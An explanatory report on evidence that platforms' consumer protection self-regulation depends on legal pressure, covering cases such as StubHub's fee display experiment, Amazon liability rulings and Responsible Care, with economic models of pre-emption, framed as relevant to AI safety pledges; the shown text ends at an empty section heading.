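# Why technology platforms' self-regulation has depended on legal pressure: consumer protection evidence and what it means for AI safety pledges

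## What does it mean to say that self-regulation depends on legal pressure?

Online platforms such as Amazon, Facebook and Uber write many of the rules under which people buy, sell and talk to one another. Self-regulation means that a company or industry writes and enforces its own rules and faces no legal penalty for breaking them. Governments often encourage this because companies know their own products and can change rules faster than a parliament can. Sceptics answer that companies rarely make costly changes for their customers until a law, a lawsuit or a credible threat of either makes refusing expensive. Evidence can support or weaken this causal claim. The claim also matters for AI companies, since many of their safety commitments began as promises that no law required.

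### Platforms and consumer protection

A platform is a company that brings together two or more groups, such as buyers and sellers or users and advertisers, and sets the rules of their dealings. Setting the rules gives it a good deal of power. The California Court of Appeal noted in *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020) that Amazon can suspend a seller who breaks its policies, destroy the seller's stock without compensation and withhold the seller's money. According to Finck's *Digital Regulation* (2017), Uber bans guns from its rides even where the law lets people carry them. Companies with these powers could do a lot to protect consumers if they chose to.

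Consumer protection here means protection against fraud (including scam advertisements and fake reviews), unsafe goods, hidden prices, misuse of personal data and harm to children. Ordinary consumer law covers much of this when people buy from a shop, but it often doesn't apply to platforms. *The role of online marketplaces in enhancing consumer protection* (Burdon, 2021), a note for the OECD, gives two reasons. In some countries, consumer law covers only businesses that sell directly to consumers, which excludes intermediaries. In others, whether an intermediary is liable depends on how much control it had over the sale, or on what it knew about illegal conduct and how it responded. Much of what platforms do to protect consumers has therefore been voluntary.

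### Self-regulation, co-regulation and legal pressure

Many arrangements fall between a purely private code and a statute. In co-regulation, industry writes or runs the rules and a public authority approves, monitors or enforces them. According to the UK government, the Advertising Standards Authority began supervising the British advertising industry's own code in 1962. This was self-regulation. After a 2003 law, the communications regulator Ofcom also made the Authority responsible for enforcing the television advertising code, an arrangement Ofcom classes as co-regulation in *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008).

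Scholars disagree about how free of outside pressure self-regulation has to be. Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, in *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, count an action as self-regulation even when the company took it because of an outside threat. That definition suits this report, because if self-regulation meant only what companies do with no thought of the law, it would be contradictory to say that it depends on legal pressure. Similarly, a voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise of conduct that no law required at the time, whether or not the company made it under pressure from a regulator.

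One of the four forms of legal pressure is a credible threat of new law. In October 2010 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, proposed to make mobile carriers warn customers about extra charges, after some people had received surprise bills of thousands of dollars. A year later the carriers' trade association promised the warnings voluntarily and the FCC put its rule on hold, according to Next TV's *FCC Puts Bill Shock Proposal on Hold*. The agency kept tracking the carriers. In *Statement of Commissioner Mignon L. Clyburn* (2012), FCC commissioner Clyburn noted that every participating carrier had introduced at least two of the four promised types of alert, and hoped the agency would still act if the voluntary effort fell short. By the deadline in April 2013 the alerts covered about 97 percent of American wireless customers, according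 to Benton's *FCC Marks Milestone in Effort to Eliminate 'Bill Shock'* (2013). Phone carriers are not platforms in the sense used here, but this sequence of threat, promise and shelved rule is common.

Companies also face liability in court. Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon from an outside seller and alleged that it exploded and burned her badly. Amazon argued that it had only run the marketplace, and the trial court agreed. The California Court of Appeal reversed, holding that Amazon could be strictly liable, meaning liable for a defective product whether or not it had been careless. The judges reasoned partly from incentives, noting that Amazon can press its sellers for safer goods and already does.

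An investigation can end in a settlement without a court ruling. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority investigated whether Amazon was doing too little about fake reviews, and in June 2025 Amazon signed undertakings, which are formal promises to the regulator. It agreed to find and remove fake reviews quickly, punish sellers who use them, and act against "catalogue abuse", in which a seller moves a good product's reviews onto a different product. A shopper might then see five-star headphones whose reviews mostly describe a phone charger.

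The last form of pressure is a legal duty that is already in force and carries penalties. British law now bans fake reviews. Since 6 April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide, without going to court, that a business has broken consumer law, and to fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Amazon case began under the CMA's older, weaker powers, but the new ones had been in force for two months when Amazon signed. Forms of pressure often overlap like this, and it is hard to tell afterwards which of them led the company to act.

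### Three versions of the claim

People who say that self-regulation depends on legal pressure may mean any of three things:

1. Platforms never improve consumer protection without law (the strong version).
2. Platforms improve it mainly under legal pressure (the moderate version).
3. Voluntary protection lasts and binds only when law stands behind it (the durability version).

One clear counterexample would disprove the strong version of the claim, that platforms never regulate themselves without a legal threat, and the *Bolger* judgment may contain one. Amazon promises to refund customers who receive defective goods from an outside seller if the seller does not respond. It markets this promise by saying that it wants people to "buy with confidence", and it kept the promise while arguing in court that it was not legally responsible for what such sellers supply. Someone who holds the strong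 version would have to find a legal threat behind the refund policy, but Amazon more likely offers refunds because they bring in sales. Ofcom's research on existing schemes also supports only a weaker claim. It found that most self-regulatory schemes arose at least partly in response to a perceived threat of legislation.

The words "most" and "partly" belong to the moderate version. If that version is true, companies should tend to add protections soon after a particular threat appears and weaken them when it recedes, and similar companies under no threat should do less. If companies improved at much the same rate with and without pressure, it would be false. Existing surveys are a poor test of this because of their choice of cases. Cusumano and colleagues tentatively concluded that self-regulation combined with credible threats of government regulation may work best. They drew on films,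 video games, broadcast advertising and airline booking systems, all of which faced the threat of government intervention. Some of the attempts succeeded and others failed, but because a threat was always present, the sample can't show what companies do without one. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) covers 23 schemes but leaves out areas where self-regulation did not work, and most of the schemes had not been independently evaluated.

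The moderate version can also become impossible to refute. Some legislator is nearly always threatening the technology industry, so a believer can find a threat behind any improvement. A testable version of the claim has to name a specific threat (a bill, a proposed rule, a lawsuit, an investigation), show that it came before the company acted, and show that it could have harmed the company enough to influence its decision.

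The durability version accepts that a company may start regulating itself without legal pressure, but denies that it will continue. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), which covers television and video-sharing services, takes roughly this view. It describes a "legislative backstop", a law ready to step in if the industry's code fails, as an important factor in getting companies to comply, and says that self-regulation should not replace the duties of the national legislator. Part of the durability version is true by definition, since a promise with no law behind it binds nobody in court. It is still an open question whether companies keep such promises once doing so hurts their business. Pledges that lapse when the legal threat fades would support the durability version, while a pledge that a company kept for years, despite real harm to its business and with no law in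 the background, would count heavily against it.

Stronger legal threats may not always make companies better at keeping their promises. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when American industrial plants that had committed to police themselves under the Clean Air Act did so, using data from 1993 to 2003. Plants followed through more often when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, which fits the claim that self-regulation depends on legal pressure. But they also followed through more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Explicit threats may therefore be better at getting companies to make promises than at getting them to follow through. Plants with a poor record were the least likely to follow through, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.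 It is uncertain whether the same pattern holds for technology platforms.

### Four comparisons

Researchers can't observe how companies would have behaved without the law, so they look for situations that come close. They can follow the same rule over time as the law behind it takes effect, weakens or disappears. If companies' conduct changes with the law, the law is a plausible cause. But other things, including technology and public opinion, change in the same years and could also explain the conduct.

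Researchers can also compare compliance rates between a country that has made a rule law and one that has left the same rule to an industry code. The compliance rate is the share of companies or products under the rule that follow it. This comparison avoids the problem of conditions changing over time, but the countries may differ in other ways that affect compliance. For example, a country that legislates may also have stronger regulators or more worried parents.

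Comparing the same company under different laws rules out more alternative explanations, since its brand, managers and software are largely the same everywhere. If it protects customers better where the law is stricter, its own values probably don't explain the difference. But the comparison can understate the law's effect if the company finds it simpler to extend the strict country's protections to everyone, because the gap then disappears even though the law caused the improvement. It can also overstate the effect if fraudsters respond to the strict rule by targeting customers elsewhere (displacement), which widens the gap.

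Of the four kinds of evidence, only a company's internal memos and emails, made public through lawsuits and leaks, bear directly on motive. A document in which managers weigh the cost of a protection against the likely fine is hard to dismiss. But litigants and journalists select which documents the public sees, and one company's memo may not reflect how other companies make decisions.

### Rival explanations

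Bad publicity can change how companies behave without legal pressure, but the effects of the two can be hard to separate. Hollywood adopted its production code in 1930 and enforced it loosely until the Legion of Decency, a Catholic organisation, threatened to call for boycotts. Cusumano and colleagues recount that legislators had by then introduced more than a hundred bills for stricter regulation across forty-four states. The studios faced both possible boycotts and possible censorship laws, and the order of events does not show which mattered more.

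Free-market writers favour competition as the explanation, arguing that a company that treats customers badly loses them to one that treats them well. Some scholars go further and argue that platforms' own rating and review systems can create the trust that once required government. Finck takes this argument seriously but rejects its conclusion, because outsiders know too little about how ratings work and a platform facing criticism may put its image before its users. Competition may partly explain the phone-bill case. The Free State Foundation (2011), a free-market think tank, pointed out that most carriers already offered optional tools for tracking usage before they promised automatic alerts. The threatened rule therefore achieved less than the 97 percent figure suggests, though the foundation acknowledged that "voluntary" has a qualified meaning when a regulator is preparing a rule.

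Platforms sometimes increase consumer protection because it has become cheaper to provide. The OECD has suggested that artificial intelligence may help platforms spot known unsafe products and rogue traders. If the cost of checking a million listings falls far enough, a platform may start checking them for that reason, even if a legislature takes an interest in the same year.

The hardest rival explanation to handle is anticipation, where companies act early because they expect a law. Strictly speaking, the law is still the cause. A company may be preparing for a rule it thinks is certain, or it may be trying to prevent the rule, which is called pre-emptive self-regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, models this second behaviour. In both cases the improvement comes before the law takes effect, so anyone who measures the law's influence only from that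 date will attribute the improvement to goodwill. It is just as easy to credit a law with behaviour that began voluntarily. The American toy industry wrote its own safety standard in 1976, and the OECD records that the federal product safety regulator made it mandatory in 2012. Someone who found toymakers following the standard in 2013 and credited the new rule would have overlooked the thirty-six years in which the standard was voluntary.

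## Why would a platform protect its users less than they would want?

The claim that platforms protect users mainly under legal pressure rests on who gains and who loses when something goes wrong. A marketplace earns a commission on every sale, including the sale of a phone charger that later catches fire and burns the buyer. The marketplace bears only part of the loss. It may have to give a refund if it promised one, lose the buyer's future business, or face a lawsuit. Buyers usually can't tell a dangerous charger from a safe one before they pay, so a marketplace that checks its sellers carefully looks much like one that doesn't, and gains few extra customers by checking.

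### The incentive as a formula

A company that cares only about profit will keep adding protective measures until the next one costs as much as it brings in:

*cost of the next measure = trust retained + expected penalties avoided*

"Trust retained" means the future profit from users who would otherwise have left or spent less. The expected penalty is the chance that the company has to pay, multiplied by the amount. The cost includes lost commission as well as staff and software. Even if users paid for the protection through higher fees, they would want the platform to keep adding measures until the next one cost as much as all the harm it prevented. The platform stops earlier because it bears only part of that harm.

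Suppose dishonest sellers on a marketplace cost buyers $15 million a year. The marketplace can hire up to four teams of investigators at $1 million each, and each extra team catches less than the one before. For every dollar of loss it prevents, it keeps 20 cents of profit from buyers who would otherwise have left. If the law makes it liable, it also expects to pay 40 cents in damages and fines for every dollar buyers lose. All the figures are invented, and those below are in millions of dollars a year.

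| Team | Buyers' losses prevented | Platform's gain without liability | Platform's gain with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Without liability, the marketplace hires one team, because a second would cost $1 million and bring in $800,000. Buyers then lose $9 million a year. With liability, it hires three teams, and buyers' losses fall to $3 million. Buyers would also choose three teams if they were paying, because a fourth would cost $1 million and save them $500,000.

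The expected penalty of 40 cents could come from a one-in-ten chance of paying four times the loss. If weaker enforcement cuts that chance to one in a hundred, the expected penalty drops to 4 cents and the marketplace goes back to a single team, even though the law hasn't changed. Penalties can also be too high. If the marketplace expected to pay $2 for each dollar lost, it would hire the fourth team, which would cost more than the extra fraud it prevented.

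### When liability helps and when it backfires

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, put similar reasoning into a formal model. A platform hosts safe and harmful firms and charges each firm a fee for every interaction with a user. Harmful firms gain more per interaction than safe ones, but the harm they cause exceeds that gain. The platform can raise its fee to try to drive harmful firms away, or it can pay to audit firms and block the harmful ones.

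If harmful firms have to compensate their victims in full, they have no reason to join a platform, and making the platform liable as well is unnecessary. The problem is harmful firms that are "judgment proof", which victims can't collect from, typically because the firms have too little money. These firms can afford a higher fee than safe firms can, so raising the fee would drive out the safe firms, and the platform can keep the harmful ones out only by auditing. Hua and Spier find that on a social network, where users don't choose which advertisers reach them, a platform with no liability will not audit at all, because it collects a fee from each harmful firm and bears none of the damage.

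Some invented numbers show how their equations work. Suppose a harmful advertiser gains $5 from each contact with a user and a safe one gains $4. One contact in ten with the harmful advertiser costs the user $100, against one in a hundred with the safe advertiser. Neither advertiser ever pays compensation. The platform charges $4, the most a safe advertiser will pay. It starts auditing only when its expected liability on a harmful contact exceeds that $4, which means damages of more than $40 per victim. The best award turns out to be $90, not the full $100. Blocking a harmful advertiser destroys the $1 of profit that the advertiser would have kept, and although Hua and Spier count this as a loss to society, the platform doesn't. If it had to pay the full $100, it would audit too much. (Readers who give a fraudster's profits no weight will want the full $100.)

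Shopping sites have a stronger incentive than social networks to check sellers without legal pressure, because wary buyers pay less and the platform's fees fall with prices. Liability would be unnecessary, and could push a site into excessive checking, if buyers could see how carefully it checks its sellers and took all of the harm into account. But buyers rarely see the checks, they may underestimate the danger, and some of the harm falls on other people, such as the neighbours when a hoverboard battery sets a house on fire. Hua and Spier conclude that liability still helps in such cases, though the right amount is usually lower for a shopping site than for a social network.

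Other economists worry more about side effects. In a model by Yasui, which Hua and Spier summarise, buyers who expect the platform to pay for any injury care less about how safe a product is, so sellers have less reason to protect their reputations. *Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2026) studies goods that infringe a brand's rights and that buyers knowingly choose because they are cheap. Liability makes the platform remove more of these copies. Inventors of original products then earn more from each buyer, but with less competition buyers get a worse deal and some leave the site. If enough leave, inventors earn less overall and develop fewer products. Whenever liability reduces innovation in this way, everyone in the model ends up worse off, including copycats and buyers. This result applies more to knock-offs than to dangerous products such as exploding batteries,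 because the copies in the model do buyers no direct harm. Both papers are also purely theoretical. They show which facts matter, such as whether sellers can pay and whether buyers can see the risk, but not how often those facts hold.

### Legal shields for hosts

In practice the law often keeps the penalty term in the formula close to zero. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for content that their users create. Hua and Spier recount that when people sued Google over losses to an unscrupulous advertiser of mobile phone services, a court dismissed the case on that ground. American courts disagree about whether platforms are liable for physical goods. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that Amazon was not a seller in the traditional sense, while California's courts ruled against it in *Bolger* and again in 2021, over a hoverboard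 that the outside seller had shipped directly. Jeon and colleagues explain that European Union law exempts hosts from liability for illegal material they don't know about, provided they remove it quickly once they do. A host may therefore prefer not to look for such material. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, argue that economics no longer justifies a broad shield, because platforms profit from bad actors and can now monitor them automatically.

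### StubHub's experiment with honest prices

StubHub, an American website where people resell tickets to concerts and sports events, has measured what protecting its users cost it. The company earns its money from fees, which in 2015 added about 15 percent to the buyer's price. It used to reveal the buyer's fee only at checkout, a practice called drip pricing. In January 2014 it voluntarily began showing the full price from the start. In *StubHub Remarks for the White House Convening on the Economic Case*, Dooley (2023), its head of government relations, said the company had believed that customers wanted this and that rivals would have to follow.

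When StubHub included fees in its listed prices, it looked more expensive next to rivals that added fees later. For seats at an AC/DC concert in Los Angeles, StubHub listed $385 and Vivid Seats listed $278, according to the music site Tone Deaf. Fees brought Vivid's price to about $349, so it was $36 cheaper, not the $107 that shoppers saw first. Professional ticket brokers reported that their StubHub sales had fallen by 15 to 50 percent, according to the trade magazine Pollstar. The *Wall Street Journal* put StubHub's loss at about 20 percent of market share, as reported in Hypebot's *StubHub Drops All-In Pricing As Promised Ticketing Revolution Fails To Materialize*. All-in pricing may not have caused all of these losses, because new competitors had entered the market and Ticketmaster was using paperless tickets to keep resale off StubHub.

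Between 19 and 31 August 2015, StubHub ran a randomised experiment to isolate the effect of how prices are displayed. Half of its several million American visitors saw fees only at checkout, while the others still saw full prices throughout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) reports that visitors who saw the fees late brought in almost 21 percent more revenue. They were 14.1 percent more likely to buy, and those who bought spent 5.4 percent more, partly because they picked better seats. Many gave up when the fee appeared, but sales still rose because so many more had reached the checkout. Fewer than a quarter went back to look for something cheaper.

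People seemed to learn little from experience. Late fees raised revenue by 15 percent even among visitors who had already been to the site at least ten times. In September, after StubHub had moved everyone to late fees, buyers who had seen them in August spent as much as buyers seeing them for the first time. The late fees did not visibly damage trust either. Buyers who had seen them were 3.3 percent less likely than other buyers to abandon StubHub over the next year. Blake and colleagues treat that figure with caution, because people who buy a ticket learn about StubHub's speed and reliability as well as its fees, and may come back for those reasons. The difference almost disappeared among people who had logged in before the test began.

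An earlier test also suggests that showing full prices upfront reduces sales. In 2012, when StubHub normally revealed its fees late in the purchase, it showed full prices from the start for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches. Visitors were about 12 percent less likely to buy tickets for those matches, though with so few matches, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

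Applying the formula to these numbers shows why StubHub stopped displaying full prices upfront. Doing so cost about a sixth of the revenue it would have earned by revealing fees only at checkout. The experiment showed no lasting gain in trust to offset that loss, and no regulator was threatening to penalize StubHub for hiding the fees. On 1 September 2015, StubHub went back to showing fees at checkout across the whole site, with an option for customers to see estimated totals earlier.

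The experiment does not separate the two effects behind the 21 percent. Some people spent more than they would have if they had known the full price, and StubHub also kept sales it would otherwise have lost to competitors, since visitors who saw full prices could leave for rival sites that looked cheaper. The figure therefore measures what it cost one firm to show full prices while others hid their fees. If every site had shown full prices, the cost to each would probably have been smaller.

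### The rule that StubHub asked for

Ticket sites faced a prisoner's dilemma. A site that shows its fees looks expensive if rivals hide theirs, and a site that hides its fees looks cheap if rivals show theirs, so each does better by hiding them, even if all of them would prefer that none did. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, drew this conclusion from a workshop they held in 2019. According to the FTC's *"That's the Ticket" Workshop* (2020), every ticket seller there that discussed fees and did not yet show full prices wanted federal law to require them. The advertising industry's self-regulatory body had by then referred StubHub to the FTC for revealing fees late in the purchase, as Manatt's *FTC Buys Admission to Online Ticket Sale Workshop* records. A law without enforcement might not have helped much. One participant told the workshop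 that three Canadian provinces had made full prices compulsory and that many sellers ignored the requirement.

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025) took effect on 12 May 2025. The agency first proposed it for every industry, then narrowed it to live-event tickets and short-term lodging, including home rentals like those on Airbnb. Businesses may still set any fees they like, but the prices they display must include all mandatory fees except government charges and shipping, which they can leave out at first. Penalties can exceed $53,000 per violation, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Today's the Day the FTC's Junk Fees Rule Goes into Effect* (2025). The FTC justified the rule partly by the problem ticket sites faced, which is that firms that want to compete on their true price lose business to firms that hide fees, so more firms start hiding them.

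StubHub had publicly supported the rule for two years, but the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that it planned to comply late. The National Football League was due to publish its schedule on 14 May, which StubHub called "a 99th percentile traffic event for us" in an internal plan that left football tickets until the final phase. The complaint also quotes a document from the following month, according to which sales had at first risen because competitors had switched to full prices before StubHub did: "Lowest lead-in price wins." The FTC sent a warning letter on 14 May. StubHub had fixed its prices by the next day, according to the *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026).

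Consumer Finance Monitor's *StubHub to Pay $10 Million for Failing to Disclose Full Price* (2026) reports that StubHub agreed to pay that sum for the three days without admitting or denying the allegations. If the allegations are accurate, the company wanted a rule for everyone and still took advantage of the few days when its rivals complied and it did not. The temptation to hide fees is greatest just after rivals stop. The case also counts against the strong version of the claim about legal pressure, because StubHub first adopted full prices without a threat from any regulator. It fits the durability version much better.

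### When profit and protection coincide

Some protections pay for themselves because customers can see them and choose the platform for them. One example is StubHub's promise to back every order, which appeared on the checkout page reproduced in the FTC complaint. The same page listed the fees without adding up the total. A guarantee makes nervous buyers more willing to pay, but showing the full price makes the ticket look more expensive, so a profit-seeking site will advertise the guarantee and hide the fee. eBay's guarantees to buyers are another example of a visible protection.

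A platform also has a stronger profit motive to protect its customers when harm reaches them quickly and they know whom to blame. A fan whose ticket fails at the stadium gate will probably blame the site that sold it, but someone whose personal data leaks may never learn which company lost it. Ratings and reviews can reveal some hidden harms, but Hua and Spier point out that sellers manipulate them and that buyers who fear retaliation hold back their complaints.

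A platform's incentive to protect its users also depends on who pays it. Sellers who are easy to sue and can afford damages bear the cost of the harm they do, which keeps many of the worst sellers away. A platform loses little by expelling an occasional cheat, but expelling a large group of paying advertisers is expensive, as Meta's internal cost estimates for scam advertising indicate.

Finally, rivals must not be able to win customers by leaving the protection out. StubHub led its market in 2014 and still lost customers this way. Competition does discipline ticket sites, as free-market writers would expect, but only on what customers compare, which was the first price on the screen. Once every site has to show the full price first, a site can no longer win customers by hiding part of it and has to offer a cheaper ticket or a smaller fee.

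## How can the threat of a law produce voluntary protection?

Companies spend money to keep laws from passing, even though a law that hasn't passed adds nothing to the "expected penalties" in the formula for a platform's incentives. American phone carriers, for example, promised bill alerts while the FCC had a rule waiting. Maxwell and colleagues explain this behaviour with an economic model in which companies restrain themselves just enough that the public no longer finds it worthwhile to campaign for a law. They wrote about pollution but thought the same reasoning also applied to areas such as safety standards and limits on advertising.

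### The model of pre-emption

Companies move first and choose a level of voluntary protection, which may be zero. Consumers see this choice and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they campaign, they pay a fixed amount to learn about the problem and organise, and then both sides spend money on lobbying. The law's strictness rises with consumers' spending and falls with companies' spending. Finally, companies make and sell their products under whatever rules apply. Since companies can foresee all of this, they can work out how much protection would persuade consumers not to campaign.

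Consumers stay at home if

*U(V) ≥ U(T) − m − f*

*V* is the level of protection companies have adopted voluntarily. *T* is the total level after a campaign, which is *V* plus whatever the law adds. *U* is what a level of protection is worth to a consumer, allowing for any rise in prices. *m* is what the consumer would spend on lobbying, and *f* is the consumer's share of the fixed cost of organising. Consumers avoid paying *m* and *f* if they accept voluntary protection, so companies can satisfy them with less protection than a campaign would win.

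For companies to volunteer, the protection must also cost them less than lobbying and then obeying the law they would otherwise face.

This example uses invented figures, in millions of dollars for a whole industry. Each unit of protection is worth 10 to consumers and costs companies 6. If companies have done nothing, a campaign produces a law requiring ten units, which are worth 100 to consumers. Companies spend 6 on lobbying. Consumers spend 20 on lobbying and 24 on organising, so they gain 56 overall.

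Companies can't prevent the campaign by offering 5.6 units, even though those are also worth 56, because consumers could accept them and campaign for more. Suppose each voluntary unit raises the total that a campaign would reach by 0.2 units and cuts consumers' lobbying costs by 1, because they have less left to campaign for. To prevent a campaign, companies then have to offer eight units, worth 80. If consumers accepted those and still campaigned, they would reach 11.6 units, worth 116. After paying 12 for lobbying and 24 for organising, they would have 80, the same as without the campaign. Companies pay 48 for the eight units, instead of the 66 that the law and the lobbying would have cost them.

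The table repeats the calculation for different costs of organising.

| Cost of organising | Voluntary units | Cost to companies | Consumers' net gain | Consumers' net gain from fighting companies that did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (a law then requires 10) | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 100 | 70 |
| 24 | 8 | 48 | 80 | 56 |
| 45 | 5 | 30 | 50 | 35 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model predicts that companies will offer just enough protection to prevent a law. An extra unit would cost them 6 and prevent nothing, while offering too little would waste money because the campaign would go ahead anyway. The model also predicts that companies will offer less as the threat fades. Voluntary protection halves as the cost of organising a campaign rises from 10 to 45, and it disappears at 80. Each missing unit hurts consumers equally in every row, so companies are responding to the cost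 of organising rather than the size of the harm.

The top row shows that consumers can be worse off when organising is easier. They end up with less when it costs almost nothing than when it costs 10. To prevent a campaign that costs so little to start, companies would have to offer more than eleven units. Fighting costs them less, so they volunteer nothing and a law follows. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that governments should be careful about funding consumer advocates. They also favour letting companies coordinate their voluntary measures, because otherwise each company would prefer to leave the expense to its rivals.

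### When everyone gains, and when a promise is enough

Maxwell and colleagues prove that successful pre-emption leaves both companies and consumers better off than if the companies had done nothing and consumers had fought for a law. The proof requires that each side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works. Companies must gain, or they would not volunteer. Consumers gain because voluntary measures strengthen their position in any later fight, so companies have to offer them more than the fight was originally worth to them. This is why consumers in the example get 80 rather than 56.

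This result is weaker than it sounds because it compares voluntary measures with a law that consumers have to pay to win. When organising costs 45, consumers accept five units although a law would have required ten. They come out ahead only because they save 65 in campaign costs, and a regulator who could impose ten units without a campaign would serve them better. Maxwell and colleagues find that lobbying produces laws that are too weak for society as a whole, since each of many consumers is tempted to leave the campaigning to others. Voluntary measures can be even weaker than those laws.

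The model also assumes that companies can't undo their voluntary measures, for instance because they have built cleaner equipment into a plant. According to Maxwell and colleagues, a non-binding restraint has no strategic effect. The second prediction therefore applies, strictly, to differences in threat between places or periods, not to a company that breaks its word. Many pledges are easy to withdraw, and a sensible public would ignore them. But if people take such a pledge at face value and stop campaigning, the company can weaken it later, as the durability version of the claim about legal pressure predicts, and its critics will have to organise again.

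Companies may also restrain themselves because they fear a boycott rather than a law. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad model a firm that activists can boycott. The firm regulates itself to prevent or end a boycott when no regulator is active, and to pre-empt a rule when one is. The published version of the paper adds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. If boycotts are often strong enough to make firms regulate themselves without an active regulator, the claim that they do so only under legal pressure is wrong even in theory.

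A single company may even volunteer in order to bring a law about, so a voluntary step shortly before a law is not always an attempt to stop it. Lyon, one of the economists behind the pre-emption model, gives DuPont as an example in the magazine Regulation (2003). DuPont was the leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and profit margins were low. In 1988, after new evidence of the damage, it volunteered to stop making them by 1999. Two years later, governments agreed to phase them out worldwide by 2000. DuPont had shown that this was feasible, and it profited most because it was ahead in developing substitutes.

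### The test on toxic releases

Since 1987, the United States has required factories to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, many of which they could otherwise release freely. The public first saw the figures in June 1989. In a 1998 working-paper version of their study, Maxwell and colleagues report that total releases of 17 of these chemicals, which they describe as unregulated at the time, fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. One explanation, based on the model, is that the published figures made it easier for people to learn about pollution and organise against it, which gave companies more reason to reduce it first.

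To test this, the economists compared American states. They measured the threat of regulation by membership in two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. States with more members had lower releases for each dollar of industrial output. Clean states might attract environmentalists, so the economists replaced each state's actual membership with the number predicted from its education, voting and other characteristics.

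The effect was real but small. One more environmental group member per thousand residents was associated with releases about 5 percent below the national average, and the average state had only 2.2 members per thousand. With membership and other factors held constant, release rates still fell each year by about 9 percent of the national average. Publishing the release figures could have caused that decline, but so could better technology. Membership is also an imperfect measure of the threat of legislation, because polluters in a state with many environmentalists risk bad publicity and boycotts as well as new laws.

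Montana was the only state where the release rate did not fall. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that organising remained too difficult there, and point to the Anaconda Copper company's long dominance of the state's politics. This fits the bottom row of the table, but one state is weak evidence.

Maxwell and colleagues also cite the 33/50 Program, in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to cut the same 17 chemicals and set no penalty for refusing. Releases of these chemicals fell by 42 percent between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22 percent for the other reported chemicals. They suggest that the programme signalled a threat of federal rules. Lyon's later article in Regulation makes that harder to accept, because he argues that American agencies tend to create voluntary programmes when political resistance has blocked stronger measures. He adds that the prospect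 of such a programme can even weaken companies' reasons to regulate themselves.

The test supports the claim that companies do more where organised opposition is stronger, but it does not separate fear of a law from other kinds of pressure. The cuts also depended from the start on a law that required companies to publish the figures.

### Responsible Care: a programme without penalties

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in the United States in 1989 and made it compulsory for members. Lyon treats the programme as an attempt to pre-empt regulation, and quotes a former president of the association who called it "the industry's franchise to operate."

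*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little the programme could enforce. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The programme contained more than a hundred management practices but set no pollution targets, so a company that had promised an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" could meet the requirement by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress each year, no outsider had to check the grades, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short. Antitrust law was part of the reason, because it limits how far competitors may punish one another.

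King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities from about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each facility's releases by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's total with the total expected for a facility of the same size in the same branch of the industry. They used these comparisons to study which firms joined and whether members cleaned up faster than other firms.

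Large firms, well-known firms, and firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made firms improve faster. They suspect that it made poor performers harder to identify. Before the programme, a company's own response to public criticism helped outsiders tell good firms from bad ones, but afterwards every member could point to the same principles.

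The comparison may understate the programme's benefits. Responsible Care asked members to help their suppliers and customers improve, and if non-members became cleaner as a result, the gap between the two groups would shrink. The industry did get cleaner over these years, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the same article, the industry responded that it had since replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. According to a federal government report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the research helped the programme improve. The stricter checks therefore came about partly because of an embarrassing study, which compulsory public data had made possible.

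The nuclear power industry set up its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Cusumano and colleagues report that observers consider it a success because the industry is small, its companies are alike, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stands behind the institute as a "gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox describe two occasions when the institute passed its own assessment of a plant to the Commission, which then inspected the plant. In one case, the Commission ordered a shutdown.

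Responsible Care also began under a threat, at least in Lyon's account, so a threat alone does not explain the difference between it and the nuclear institute. The nuclear institute could refer a poor performer to someone with the power to punish it. This fits Short and Toffel's finding that industrial plants kept their promises more often when regulators watched them closely. The pre-emption model does not allow for companies that promise restraint and then fail to deliver it.

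### Does the public stand down?

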